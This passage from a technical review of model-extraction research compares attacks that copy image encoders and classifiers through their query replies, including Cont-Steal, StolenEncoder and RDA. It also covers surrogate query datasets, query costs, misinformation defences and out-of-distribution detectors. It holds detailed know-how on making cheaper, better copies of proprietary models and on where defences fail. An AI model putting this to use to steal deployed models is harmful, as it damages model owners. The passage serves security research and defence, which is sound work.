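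Some of this difference is expected, because the squared-error copy made with CIFAR-10 queries already agreed with the target on 78.5% of test images, which left less room for improvement. But Cont-Steal removed 66% of the remaining disagreement with STL-10 queries and only 28% with CIFAR-10 queries, so the lack of room isn't the whole explanation. An encoder pretrained with MoCo, another contrastive method, gave a similar result. With STL-10 queries, agreement was 84.1% for Cont-Steal and 47.9% for squared error. With CIFAR-10 queries, Cont-Steal reached 85.7%, a gap of 1.6 points between the two query sets.

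These are mild tests of mismatch, since STL-10 is so similar to CIFAR-10. The supplement has harder tests for the three large public encoders ViT, MAE and CLIP. The next table shows how many points lower agreement was with each surrogate dataset than with CIFAR-10 queries, first under squared error and then under Cont-Steal. These differences are not strictly mismatch gaps, since CIFAR-10 was only the downstream task.

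| Surrogate dataset | ViT | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 19.2 → 2.5 | 10.4 → 8.8 | 26.5 → −1.6 |
| SVHN | 15.8 → 2.3 | 13.6 → 16.4 | 23.7 → −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.3 → 27.1 | 16.0 → 21.1 | 35.0 → 29.1 |

Cont-Steal raised agreement in every case, and for CLIP it made pictures of house numbers as useful as photographs of animals and vehicles. But the gap grew for three of the nine combinations, because Cont-Steal improved the copy made with CIFAR-10 queries more. ViT's copy, for example, gained 9.4 points with Fashion-MNIST queries and 22.2 with CIFAR-10 queries. The benefit therefore doesn't simply increase with mismatch. Fashion-MNIST may be too uniform for Cont-Steal, since cropping and recolouring a grey picture of a shirt can't add the textures and backgrounds found in a photograph.

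While testing a defence, Sha and colleagues also compared the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 target with those of a Cont-Steal copy made using images of house numbers. Their cosine similarity was only 0.39, though an independent encoder scored 0.00 against the target.

### Augmentation or contrast

Cont-Steal differs from the squared-error attack in four ways. The copy trains on altered images, the target replies to altered images, the loss compares only the directions of embeddings, and it includes other images. Sha and colleagues did not change these one at a time, but their supplement compares Cont-Steal with attacks that share some of them. All of the copies in this table have the same SimCLR encoder as their target:

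| Attack | Agreement, CIFAR-10 queries | Agreement, STL-10 queries | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 78.5% | 49.9% | 28.6 points |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 21.3% | 17.8% | 3.5 points |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% | 4.5 points |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% | 80.6% | 2.0 points |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% | 1.6 points |

(The gap for the divergence is small only because the attack failed with both datasets.)

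With STL-10 queries, Cont-Steal gained 33.0 points and StolenEncoder gained 26.7. StolenEncoder uses augmented images but never compares one image with another, so augmentation can produce most of the improvement without such comparisons. The remaining 6.3 points could come from the comparisons, from the additional replies that Cont-Steal collects, or from its different measure of distance.

The InfoNCE result complicates this because it is unclear from the supplement whether Sha and colleagues augmented the images in that run. InfoNCE is the standard contrastive loss used in SimCLR. They say that their own loss adds more comparisons between different images, and that augmentation also distinguishes Cont-Steal from the earlier attacks with InfoNCE. If their InfoNCE run used unaltered images, contrast without augmentation also nearly closed the gap. Otherwise, the run can't be used to separate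 the effects of contrast and augmentation.

Dziedzic and colleagues separately tested copies of a CIFAR-10 encoder. With 9,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images as queries, the copies trained with squared error and with InfoNCE both reached 75.5% accuracy. They also queried the encoder with images of house numbers, but did not state whether they altered these images. The resulting copies reached the following accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the target had 79.0%. The soft nearest neighbour loss is contrastive, like InfoNCE.

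| House numbers sent | Squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

At about 10,000 queries, the mismatch gap was 16.2 points for both squared error and InfoNCE. InfoNCE began to help only at larger budgets, where squared error had almost stopped improving. No matching run used 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries for this target, so the results don't show how much InfoNCE reduced the gap at that budget.

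Their attacks on an ImageNet encoder don't show that a contrastive loss helps more when the query data differ from the training data. With 50,000 of the encoder's own pretraining images, InfoNCE beat squared error on all five downstream tests. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it beat squared error on three tests and lost on two. One of those losses was on CIFAR-10 itself, where InfoNCE reached 61.8% and squared error reached 75.7%.

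### The cost of fresh replies

Cont-Steal sends a newly altered version of each image to the target on every pass, so N images and L passes require N × L queries, whereas StolenEncoder reuses one reply per image.

This undermines Sha and colleagues' cost comparison. They estimate that training a SimCLR encoder from scratch costs $58.68 and that copying it costs $11.83, including $10 for queries, which covers 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. If an attacker had 10,000 images and sent a new version of each on 100 passes, the queries would cost $1,000, much more than training the encoder. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that papers state query budgets explicitly, and here the missing budget determines whether copying is cheaper than training.

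Sha and colleagues also tried smaller datasets and shorter training, which allows a rough comparison at the same number of queries. With a tenth of the STL-10 images and ten passes, Cont-Steal makes as many queries as an attack that sends the whole dataset once. It reached 56.2% agreement, compared with 47.9% for squared error on the whole dataset. StolenEncoder, which also needs only one reply per image, had reached 76.6% with STL-10 queries. An attacker who pays per query may therefore do better with StolenEncoder than with a short run of Cont-Steal.

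### Averaging the target's replies

In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the advantages of altered queries without querying the target again on every training pass. Their method, RDA, makes ten altered crops of each surrogate image, sends each crop to the target once, and stores the average of the ten embeddings. It then trains the copy to match that average on other crops of the same image.

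Wu and colleagues think a single embedding is a poor training goal when the query images are unlike the target's pretraining data. StolenEncoder assumes that altering an image barely changes the target's embedding of it, which may not hold for such images. As evidence, they cut one image into 50 crops and found that the crops' embeddings were closer to their average than to the embedding of the whole image. But an average is close to the points that went into it almost by construction, so this would probably happen with any encoder.

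There is a better argument for averaging, at least with squared error. If f₁ to fₙ are the target's embeddings of n crops, p is their average and g is the copy's embedding of another crop, then

(1/n) · Σ ‖g − fᵢ‖² = ‖g − p‖² + (1/n) · Σ ‖p − fᵢ‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the copy, so training on the average pushes the copy in the same direction as training on all n replies separately. More replies only make p a better estimate of the target's typical embedding of that image, and ten may be enough. Wu and colleagues varied the number of replies from 1 to 100 and saw no improvement beyond ten.

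The RDA loss has two parts. The discriminating loss is close to Cont-Steal's, with the stored averages in place of the target's fresh embeddings. It also omits P from the denominator, which turns the 0.17 in the earlier example into −1.69 and keeps a strong pull towards the right embedding even after the copy has separated the images. The aligning loss compares the copy with the average of the same image only:

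A = log ‖g − p‖² − log sim(g, p)

where the similarity is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes an error matter more when it is already small. A rise in squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the loss, but a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

### RDA compared with the earlier attacks

Wu and colleagues gave four attacks the same 2,500 images from TinyImageNet and the same target, a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the copies' accuracy as a percentage of the target's:

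| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2,500 | 63.4% | 20.3% | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.0% | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 80.4% | 95.6% | 88.5% |
| RDA, one reply per image | 2,500 | 83.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten replies per image | 25,000 | 85.9% | 101.6% | 93.7% |

An independent rerun of Cont-Steal again beat squared error by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, StolenEncoder achieved nearly all of that improvement with a hundredth of the queries, much as in the supplement by Sha and colleagues. Cont-Steal was far ahead of StolenEncoder on traffic signs, and it also led on Food-101, with 79.3% of the target's accuracy against 40.0%. The choice of attack can therefore look unimportant or decisive depending on which downstream task is tested.

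RDA with one reply per image, and so no embeddings to average, did slightly better than Cont-Steal, which used a hundred times as many queries. Fresh replies on every pass are therefore clearly not necessary. Averaging ten replies added another 4.0 points.

For a fixed number of queries, RDA was more accurate with more images than with more views of each image. With 2,500 queries, it reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2,500 images, 71.4% from 1,250 images with two views each, and 65.4% from 500 images with five views each. StolenEncoder reached 72.0% from 2,500 images. With 25,000 queries, StolenEncoder reached 76.2% from 25,000 images, while RDA reached 78.5% from 2,500 images with ten views each. Wu and colleagues left Cont-Steal out of these comparisons because, at 100 passes, it could have used only 25 images with 2,500 queries or 250 images with 25,000.

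There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. In this rerun, StolenEncoder reached 63.7% of its target's accuracy on traffic signs, far below the 98% Liu and colleagues reported. But Liu and colleagues used a larger copy and a more flexible downstream classifier, and Wu and colleagues had to write their own version of the attack, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Wu and colleagues also tested each copy on CIFAR-10 after every pass and kept the best one, which an attacker with only mismatched data couldn't do.

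### Do other images act as reference points?

Sha and colleagues believe that Cont-Steal works because the embeddings of other images serve as "anchors" that help locate each embedding in its space. In their plots, the Cont-Steal copy reproduces the pattern of the target's embeddings better than the squared-error copy does. The plots confirm that the Cont-Steal copy is better but don't show why.

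When the Cont-Steal paper removed one of the two groups of comparisons from the loss, agreement fell from 81.7% to 31.4% with STL-10 queries and from 65.5% to 17.6% with house numbers. According to the text, the removed comparisons were those with the copy's own embeddings, S, but the table's labels refer to those with the target's embeddings, T. The text and table also differ on whether the target was trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. If S was removed, the result is hard to reconcile with that of InfoNCE, which according to the paper makes fewer comparisons than Cont-Steal but still reached 80.6% with a different target.

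Agreement fell as batch size grew, from 82.7% with 16 images to 81.3% with 128 and 77.5% with 256. Each image has 30 comparisons with other images in a batch of 16 and 510 in a batch of 256, so these results show no benefit from more reference points. Larger batches also mean fewer training steps per pass, however, which could hide a benefit.

Wu and colleagues provide the most informative test, because they changed the loss while keeping RDA's images, crops and averaged embeddings the same:

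| Loss | Compares different images | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | SVHN | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No | 65.7% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 61.0% |
| Cosine similarity | No | 80.2% | 55.5% | 75.9% | 72.5% |
| InfoNCE | Yes | 74.0% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Discriminating loss | Yes | 75.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Aligning loss | No | 79.7% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
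| Discriminating and aligning | Yes | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

Replacing squared error with cosine similarity improved the average by 11.5 points, with no reference to other images. The result was as good as that of the discriminating loss and better than InfoNCE. So squared error was a weak baseline, and much of what looks like the benefit of contrast may come from comparing directions. The relation between the two measures suggests why:

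‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2 · ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ · (1 − sim(a, b))

Squared error also penalises differences in length, and it gives more weight to the direction of long embeddings than of short ones. A copy can waste much of its training on lengths that matter little to a downstream classifier. This is only a possible explanation, since Wu and colleagues didn't test lengths separately. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which had failed for Sha and colleagues, averaged 70.6% here, so the details of an implementation can matter as much as the choice of loss.)

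Contrast seems to have helped on traffic signs, where the discriminating loss beat cosine similarity by 10.2 points, but it did 4.7 points worse on CIFAR-10, the target's own task. Wu and colleagues also found that more weight on the aligning loss improved the copy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but hurt it on traffic signs. They suggest that aligning makes the copy overfit the surrogate images, and that it still helps on SVHN because house numbers resemble TinyImageNet images, though that resemblance seems unlikely. Another possibility is that the copy learns general features from the surrogate images themselves through contrast, as a model trained with SimCLR does without any target. Part of the gain on traffic signs would then come from the attacker's own training rather than from the target.

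Pushing images' embeddings apart can also conflict with how the target arranges them. CLIP's embeddings are less evenly spread than those of Google's ImageNet encoder, so Wu and colleagues gave the aligning loss 20 times the weight of the discriminating loss when they copied CLIP.

### The gap that remains

The better losses have not made the surrogate dataset irrelevant. Wu and colleagues ran RDA on the CIFAR-10 encoder with 2,500 images from each of four datasets, using ten replies per image:

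| Surrogate dataset | Test on CIFAR-10 | Test on traffic signs | Test on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Traffic signs | 68.5% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
| SVHN | 63.6% | 42.0% | 68.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the mismatch gap was 1.9 points with TinyImageNet queries, 12.8 with traffic signs and 17.7 with house numbers. Even for reading traffic signs, querying with traffic signs gave a worse copy than querying with TinyImageNet, and house numbers gave the worst copy for reading house numbers. Variety in the queries mattered more than resemblance to the downstream task, as it often had for classifiers.

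Cont-Steal's gap for CLIP with house numbers was near zero, a very different result, but the targets, losses and numbers of images also differed. Oliynyk and colleagues advise comparing attacks on the same target, or on targets trained to about the same performance. None of the experiments covered here ran both attacks with a narrow surrogate dataset under those conditions.

*Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended data-free extraction from classifiers to encoders, for attackers who have no suitable images.

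## 2023 and 2024: tests of whether unrelated queries or the attacker's own data do the work

An attacker who already has some of the target's training data may gain little from also sending unrelated queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that in-distribution data explains most of the success of model extraction, and that unrelated queries help only if the target's behaviour on them reflects its behaviour on the task. They tested the first claim by giving attackers different shares of the training data, and the second by changing the target's replies to unfamiliar inputs and measuring how much worse the copies became. The second test is good evidence about why unrelated queries work, but the first claim holds for only some surrogate datasets.

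### Boundaries outside the task

Shafran and colleagues start with a straight line that separates two classes. To copy it, the attacker has to estimate one parameter. They then add boundaries outside the region where the task's inputs lie, which raises the number of parameters to five. Adding more boundaries raises it to nine, although the classifier still behaves exactly the same on the task.

To see why this hurts the attacker, suppose the inputs are points (x, y) and the target answers A above the line y = m·x and B below it, so the slope m is the only parameter. If the target answers A at (1, 0.5), then m must be less than 0.5. An A at (100, 50) gives the same information, because the same line separates the classes there, so the attacker can learn m from points far outside the task region. Now suppose that another boundary decides the labels of all points more than 10 units from the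 origin. The reply at (100, 50) then gives no information about m. An attacker who doesn't know where the task region ends can't tell which replies depend on m, and may have to work out all nine parameters to learn m.

Shafran and colleagues also argue that an attacker without prior knowledge is unlikely to choose inputs from the task's region by chance. If the task's inputs cover half of the possible range in each dimension, they fill a quarter of a two-dimensional space but less than a thousandth of a ten-dimensional one, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. This is a good argument against querying with random pixels, but it applies less to photographs, which are far from random points in that space.

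The researchers allow two exceptions. Outside queries do reveal the boundaries of the task if the two distributions are similar enough, or if training finds a predictable solution, as when the line continues. Ordinary networks probably fall between the two versions of the example, because they use the same layers on every input.

### Adding unrelated queries to training data

Shafran and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 target that Truong and colleagues had trained for their data-free attack, DFME. Their text target was a BERT model trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Both targets returned full posteriors. A baseline attacker queried the target with only a random share of the target's training inputs and trained a copy on the replies.

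| Share of the training data | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target | 95.54% | 83.64% |

With a tenth of the data, the text copy was within six points of its target, and the image copy was 16 points short.

Other attackers started with the same shares and added unrelated inputs until they had as many queries as the target had training examples. For CIFAR-10, these inputs were random pixels, SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. For MNLI, they were strings of random letters, random sequences of real words, or sentences from Wikipedia. DFME needs far more queries, so Shafran and colleagues gave it 20 million and tested it with at most 30% of the training data.

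Unrelated queries helped most when the attacker had little of the training data. On CIFAR-10, they raised accuracy by "up to 50%" for an attacker with 1% of the data and by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. The 50% probably means percentage points. The baseline copy made from 1% of the data, or 500 images, had an accuracy of roughly 40%. A relative gain of 50% would bring it to only about 60%, while a gain of 50 points would bring it to about 90%. The latter fits much better with the 93.5% that Truong and colleagues had already reached against this target with CIFAR-100 images alone. For the 1.4% gain, the difference hardly matters, since the two readings give 93.5% and 93.4%.

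The small gain from unrelated images doesn't show that they were nearly worthless, because at this stage more training images would also add little. Truong and colleagues' copy made from all 50,000 training images reached 95.2%, so doubling the attacker's data from 25,000 training images to 50,000 would add about 3.1 points, compared with up to 1.4 points from the best set of 25,000 unrelated images.

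Most kinds of query let attackers with none of the training data do much better than guessing. Random pixels and random text gave clearly worse copies than the other sources. DFME's images are also synthetic, but it succeeded with 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues suggest that inputs unlike natural data can work only with a very large number of queries.

Because the two studies used the same target, their results can be combined to compare the value of different images:

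| Queries | Number | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50,000 | 66.6% |
| Target's training images | 5,000 | 79.2% |
| DFME's synthetic images | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Target's training images | 25,000 | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 93.5% |
| Target's training images | 50,000 | 95.2% |

Truong and colleagues chose the best of several training settings for the surrogate datasets, so differences of a point or two mean little. But 50,000 images of house numbers were clearly less useful than a tenth of the training data, and 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs were about as useful as half of it. In-distribution data therefore explains most of the success only when it is compared with a poor surrogate dataset.

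In the journal version, *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than how an attacker chooses queries. The evidence for this is stronger. In *Knockoff Nets*, selecting adaptively from unrelated photographs changed accuracy by less than five points, while in the table above the choice of image source changes it by nearly 27 points at the same budget.

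### The target as a source of labels

An attacker who has suitable inputs but no labels can get the labels from the target. Shafran and colleagues tested whether the target's replies are better for training a copy than ordinary labels. They trained copies on the same inputs with the target's posteriors, with its predicted labels, and with the true labels from the dataset. All three gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNLI, and the copies learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that the target is merely a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could have got elsewhere.

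This seems to contradict the distillation research, in which posteriors were more useful than labels. The kind of query probably explains the difference. When Atli and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs, the copy scored 17.5 points lower with labels alone than with posteriors. Shafran and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Posteriors helped somewhat when the attacker had little training data and sent inputs very different from it, and they helped less as either condition changed. A photograph of a horse has an obvious label, so the posteriors add little to it, but CIFAR-10 has no class for a house, so the copy can learn only from the target's mixture of wrong answers.

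The target can therefore be described as a labelling service only for in-distribution queries. No annotator can tell the attacker how a particular network would divide its probability between "horse" and "dog" for a photograph of a house. If unrelated queries improve a copy, the improvement comes from information that the attacker can get only from the target.

### False replies to unfamiliar inputs

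Shafran and colleagues tested where the benefit of unrelated queries comes from by modifying the target so that those queries no longer revealed how it behaves on the task. The modified target first checks whether an input looks like its training data. If its confidence is above a threshold, it returns its real posteriors. Otherwise it returns a false prediction.

The false predictions are random but consistent. The researchers placed a set of anchor points among the target's internal features and randomly assigned a class to each. For an unfamiliar input, the modified target finds the nearest anchor and draws a prediction from a statistical model of predictions for that anchor's class. Inputs with similar features usually have the same anchor, so they get similar false predictions. The modified target therefore looks like an ordinary classifier with smooth regions and boundaries, but these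 boundaries are unrelated to the task. This is a practical version of the line example with extra boundaries outside the task region.

This is a demanding test for the copy because the false replies are consistent. They give it a definite but wrong function to learn, which it has to represent with the same layers it uses for the task. Pure noise would contain no pattern to learn and would mainly slow training down.

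The attackers again started with different shares of the training data. They added as many unrelated queries as there were training examples, or 20 million for DFME. These queries had improved the copies of attackers with little data when the target was unmodified. With the modified target, the copies' accuracy fell towards that of an attacker who sent no extra queries, and sometimes below it. The drop was largest for attackers with the least training data. The researchers could also vary how many queries received false replies by changing the threshold, since a higher threshold sends more inputs to the false model.

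This is causal evidence because Shafran and colleagues changed the replies and kept the queries the same. When an attacker switches from house numbers to CIFAR-100 photographs, both the images and the replies change, so either could explain a better copy. Here the attacker sent the same kind of images to a target that still answered as before when it was confident. The benefit of unrelated images depended on what the target returned. If those images had helped mainly by exposing the copy to more pictures, much of the benefit should have remained despite the false replies. This was a serious possibility because Liu and colleagues had pretrained a fairly good encoder on their surrogate images without using any replies.

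The test shows that extraction fails when the target's replies to queries outside its task have no connection to the task, as anyone would expect. It doesn't show how informative an ordinary target's replies are. Owners have to build a target like the one tested deliberately, as with the non-transferable classifier described earlier. Truong and colleagues' copy shows that the unmodified CIFAR-10 target gave useful replies even to images of house numbers.

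If the target had refused to answer unfamiliar inputs, the attacker would have ended up with the baseline copy. Any fall below the baseline therefore comes from learning false boundaries. The experiment combines two effects, withholding information and supplying misinformation, and only the first bears directly on why unrelated queries normally help.

With text queries, false replies clearly hurt attackers who sent random letters but did less harm to those who sent Wikipedia sentences or random sequences of real words. Shafran and colleagues explain that these inputs resemble the real MNLI data, so the target's check accepts many of them as familiar and the attacker receives true replies. This makes the weaker effect compatible with their explanation, but it also makes text a poorer test of it, because the intervention left the replies to much of the supposedly unrelated data unchanged. It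 is a little surprising that random words count as similar to English sentences, but apparently the vocabulary alone is enough to make the model confident.

### Defences that use the same principle

Model owners can use false replies as a defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi, who later worked on MAZE, proposed this in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), before Shafran and colleagues used false replies in an experiment. Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that a CIFAR-10 classifier was usually more confident on real test images than on an attacker's queries, either CIFAR-100 photographs or synthetic images. Their target therefore gives true replies when it is confident and misleading ones when it isn't.

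They increased this difference in confidence by training the target on a collection of unrelated images too, with the goal of spreading its probability evenly over all classes for each of them. They also trained a second network, the misinformation model, to avoid the correct class. The reply mixes the two networks' posteriors:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν · (c − τ)))

f is the real model, f̂ is the misinformation model, c is the real model's highest posterior and τ is the threshold. With ν = 1,000, as in their experiments, the mixture is almost a switch. Suppose τ is 0.90. An input with a confidence of 0.91 gives α = 0.00005, so the customer receives practically the true reply, and a confidence of 0.89 gives α = 0.99995.

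Kariyappa and Qureshi ran the Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries on targets trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower. They report that the defence reduced accuracy by up to 40% for the copies and by less than 0.5% for ordinary users. With the defence, each reply took less than twice as much computation.

They also compared Adaptive Misinformation with Prediction Poisoning, a defence that distorts the replies to every query, familiar or not. On Flowers-17, with both defended targets at about 91% accuracy, copies reached 63.6% against Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation. The comparison is fair, but the undefended target had 98.2% accuracy, so either defence lowered accuracy for ordinary users by about seven points at that setting, whereas the headline result showed almost no loss.

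When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the distortion in Prediction Poisoning until the target's own accuracy fell to 0%, copies of the MNIST and Flowers-17 targets still reached close to 50%. The distorted posteriors remained correlated with the real ones, and the copies learned from that correlation. A third defence, which altered the posteriors but kept the top label, made the copies only slightly worse. These results support the explanation, which Shafran and colleagues later tested, that a copy can learn from wrong replies if they vary with the target's real function, and fails if they don't.

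Training the target to give flat posteriors on unrelated images also changes its true replies to such images, so part of the protection could come from this training rather than from the misinformation model. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises the whole group of defences for requiring heavy computation and making unfavourable trade-offs, and proposes building the protection into the target's own parameters instead.

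### How well unrelated queries can be recognised

All of this depends on telling unrelated queries from ordinary ones. When Atli and colleagues retested Knockoff Nets, they built a separate detector to do this. They took a ResNet-101 network pretrained on ImageNet, left its layers unchanged, and trained a new last layer to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the target's test images to represent ordinary customers' queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs to represent attackers' queries.

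The next table also shows the result of simply comparing the target's confidence with a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary queries pass:

| Target | New detector: attack queries caught | New detector: ordinary queries passed | Confidence threshold: attack queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 63% | 56% | 13% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| Retinas | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 77% |
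| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 33% |

The new detector did almost as well when the attacker sent OpenImages photographs, which the detector had not seen in training. It failed on the object classifier, whose training images look much like ImageNet's. Atli and colleagues consider the detector unsuitable for such a general classifier, where it would wrongly flag 44% of ordinary queries.

Confidence alone was a poor way to detect unrelated queries. The retina classifier was so confident about ordinary photographs that the threshold caught only 5% of them, as expected if confidence didn't distinguish them from retinas at all. Another method, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, caught 99%. Kariyappa and Qureshi improved their confidence check by training on unrelated images, so these figures don't apply directly to their defence. They do show that a defence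 that gives false replies when confidence is low would miss most unrelated queries to some ordinary targets.

When attacks are rare, even an error rate of a few per cent can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives a million queries, 10,000 of them from an attacker. A detector that classifies 96% of each kind correctly would flag 9,600 attack queries and 39,600 ordinary ones, so four out of five flagged queries would come from honest customers. The false alarm rate could be higher in practice, because Atli and colleagues tested with images from the same carefully prepared datasets as the training images, whereas customers also send blurred, badly lit or irrelevant pictures.

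The detector's success also counts against the claim that unrelated queries work because they are similar to the training data. It could separate ImageNet photographs from traffic signs 99% of the time, yet in the main retest, a copy trained on such photographs had reached 97% of the traffic-sign target's accuracy. Similarity can't explain this result, so if Shafran and colleagues are right, it must fall under their other exception, in which training leads to a predictable solution. The pretrained weights that the target and copy shared may have made the solution more predictable.

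Atli and colleagues recognise that no method that judges inputs by their distribution can tell an attacker from ordinary customers if both send images from the same distribution. They think many attackers could get such images, because search engines and data vendors offer material on almost any subject. Truong and colleagues had expected such images to be hard to get for the most valuable models. If they are scarce, this kind of defence stops the attacker from using other images instead, so extraction depends on in-distribution data, as it does with Shafran and colleagues' modified target. The defence protects very little when in-distribution images are easy to get.

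### Whether copying saves money

Shafran and colleagues also questioned the motive for extraction, since an attacker who wants a cheap model gains nothing if the queries cost more than training one from scratch. They put the cost of labelling a training set at $2,400. DFME uses 20 million queries, so each query would have to cost less than $0.00012 ($2,400 / 20,000,000) for the attack to be cheaper.

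Prices from the studies covered earlier show how demanding this is:

| Source of the price | Cost per query | 20 million queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon digit model, Tramèr and colleagues | $0.00011 | $2,150 | $11 |
| Estimate by Sha and colleagues | $0.001 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Clarifai encoder, Liu and colleagues | $0.0032 | $64,000 | $320 |

Only the 2016 price for a simple model passes the test, and it barely does. The argument is convincing against attacks that generate their own queries, at least when people can label the data cheaply.

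It is much weaker against attacks that use real photographs. Zhu and colleagues' E³ used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier to within one percentage point of its accuracy. At any of these prices, the queries would have cost a small fraction of $2,400. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't save on both data and queries unless the unrelated data reveals how the target behaves on the task. Varied photographs often do reveal this behavior for classifiers of everyday objects, so the exception covers a large part of the published attacks.

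Paid labelling isn't clearly the better option for in-distribution images either. If $2,400 pays for the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each label costs 4.8 cents. Even Clarifai's price is 15 times lower. The target's labels contain its errors, but in Shafran and colleagues' own experiments, copies trained on them were about as accurate as copies trained on true labels. Both options also assume that the attacker already has the images, so the comparison doesn't help someone who can't get any retina photographs, for example.

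Labels can also cost much more than in this example. Grading eye disease, unlike recognising a horse, takes a specialist, and Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a case where there may be no cheaper source of labels than the target.

Contrastive encoders learn without labels, and the main expense of training them is computing, so the cost of copying one should be compared with the cost of computing rather than of labels. CLIP's pretraining took roughly 4,700 times as many processor-hours as Liu and colleagues' copy. The processors may not have been equally fast, but that is unlikely to explain so large a ratio.

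Shafran and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their experiments don't carry over simply to encoders. An embedding has no highest posterior to compare with a threshold, so an owner would need another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Human labels also can't replace an encoder's replies, because no annotator could supply the 512 numbers that a particular encoder returns for an image. But in-distribution queries may be similarly useful for copying both kinds of model. When Dziedzic and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 encoder with squared error, 9,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a better copy than 50,000 images of house numbers, much as 5,000 training images had beaten 50,000 images of house numbers for the classifier.

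## How data difficulty, pretraining and the choice of test set change the measured result

Most comparisons of surrogate datasets also changed something else, such as the number of queries or how the copy was trained. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) made these factors easier to separate by training three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacking each in 180 ways. The attacks combined three surrogate datasets, three architectures for the copy, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the queries. The targets returned only labels.

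One target was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. The copies were either SimpleNets trained from scratch or ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogate datasets were CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes, mostly from ImageNet), and pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from prompts such as "cat photo". The table shows how often ResNet-18 copies agreed with their targets on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images after 45,000 randomly chosen queries:

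| Target | Target's accuracy | CIFAR-10 queries | CINIC-10 queries | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 91.71% | 87.83% | 78.78% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

The mismatch gap was between 3.7 and 3.9 points for CINIC-10 and between 12.9 and 21.4 for the generated images. It also changed with the query budget. For the pretrained target, the gap fell from 9.3 points at 1,000 queries to 3.7 at 45,000 with CINIC-10, but grew from 15.6 to 21.4 with generated images. Adding more generated images helped so little that 45,000 of them produced a worse copy than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave 82.7% agreement.

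The CIFAR-10 queries are an unusually favourable baseline. The researchers kept the test images for testing, so these queries must have come from the training set, whose images the targets had probably learned to label almost perfectly. The targets' replies to them are therefore close to the true labels and reveal few of the targets' mistakes. A ResNet-34 copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct answers on the test set but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. The copy made with CINIC-10 reproduced 93.5% and 42.3%, calculated from the published figures. It may have matched more of the mistakes partly because it made more errors overall, and networks tend to fail on the same hard images. CINIC-10 had no such advantage with the pretrained target, which made only 286 errors.

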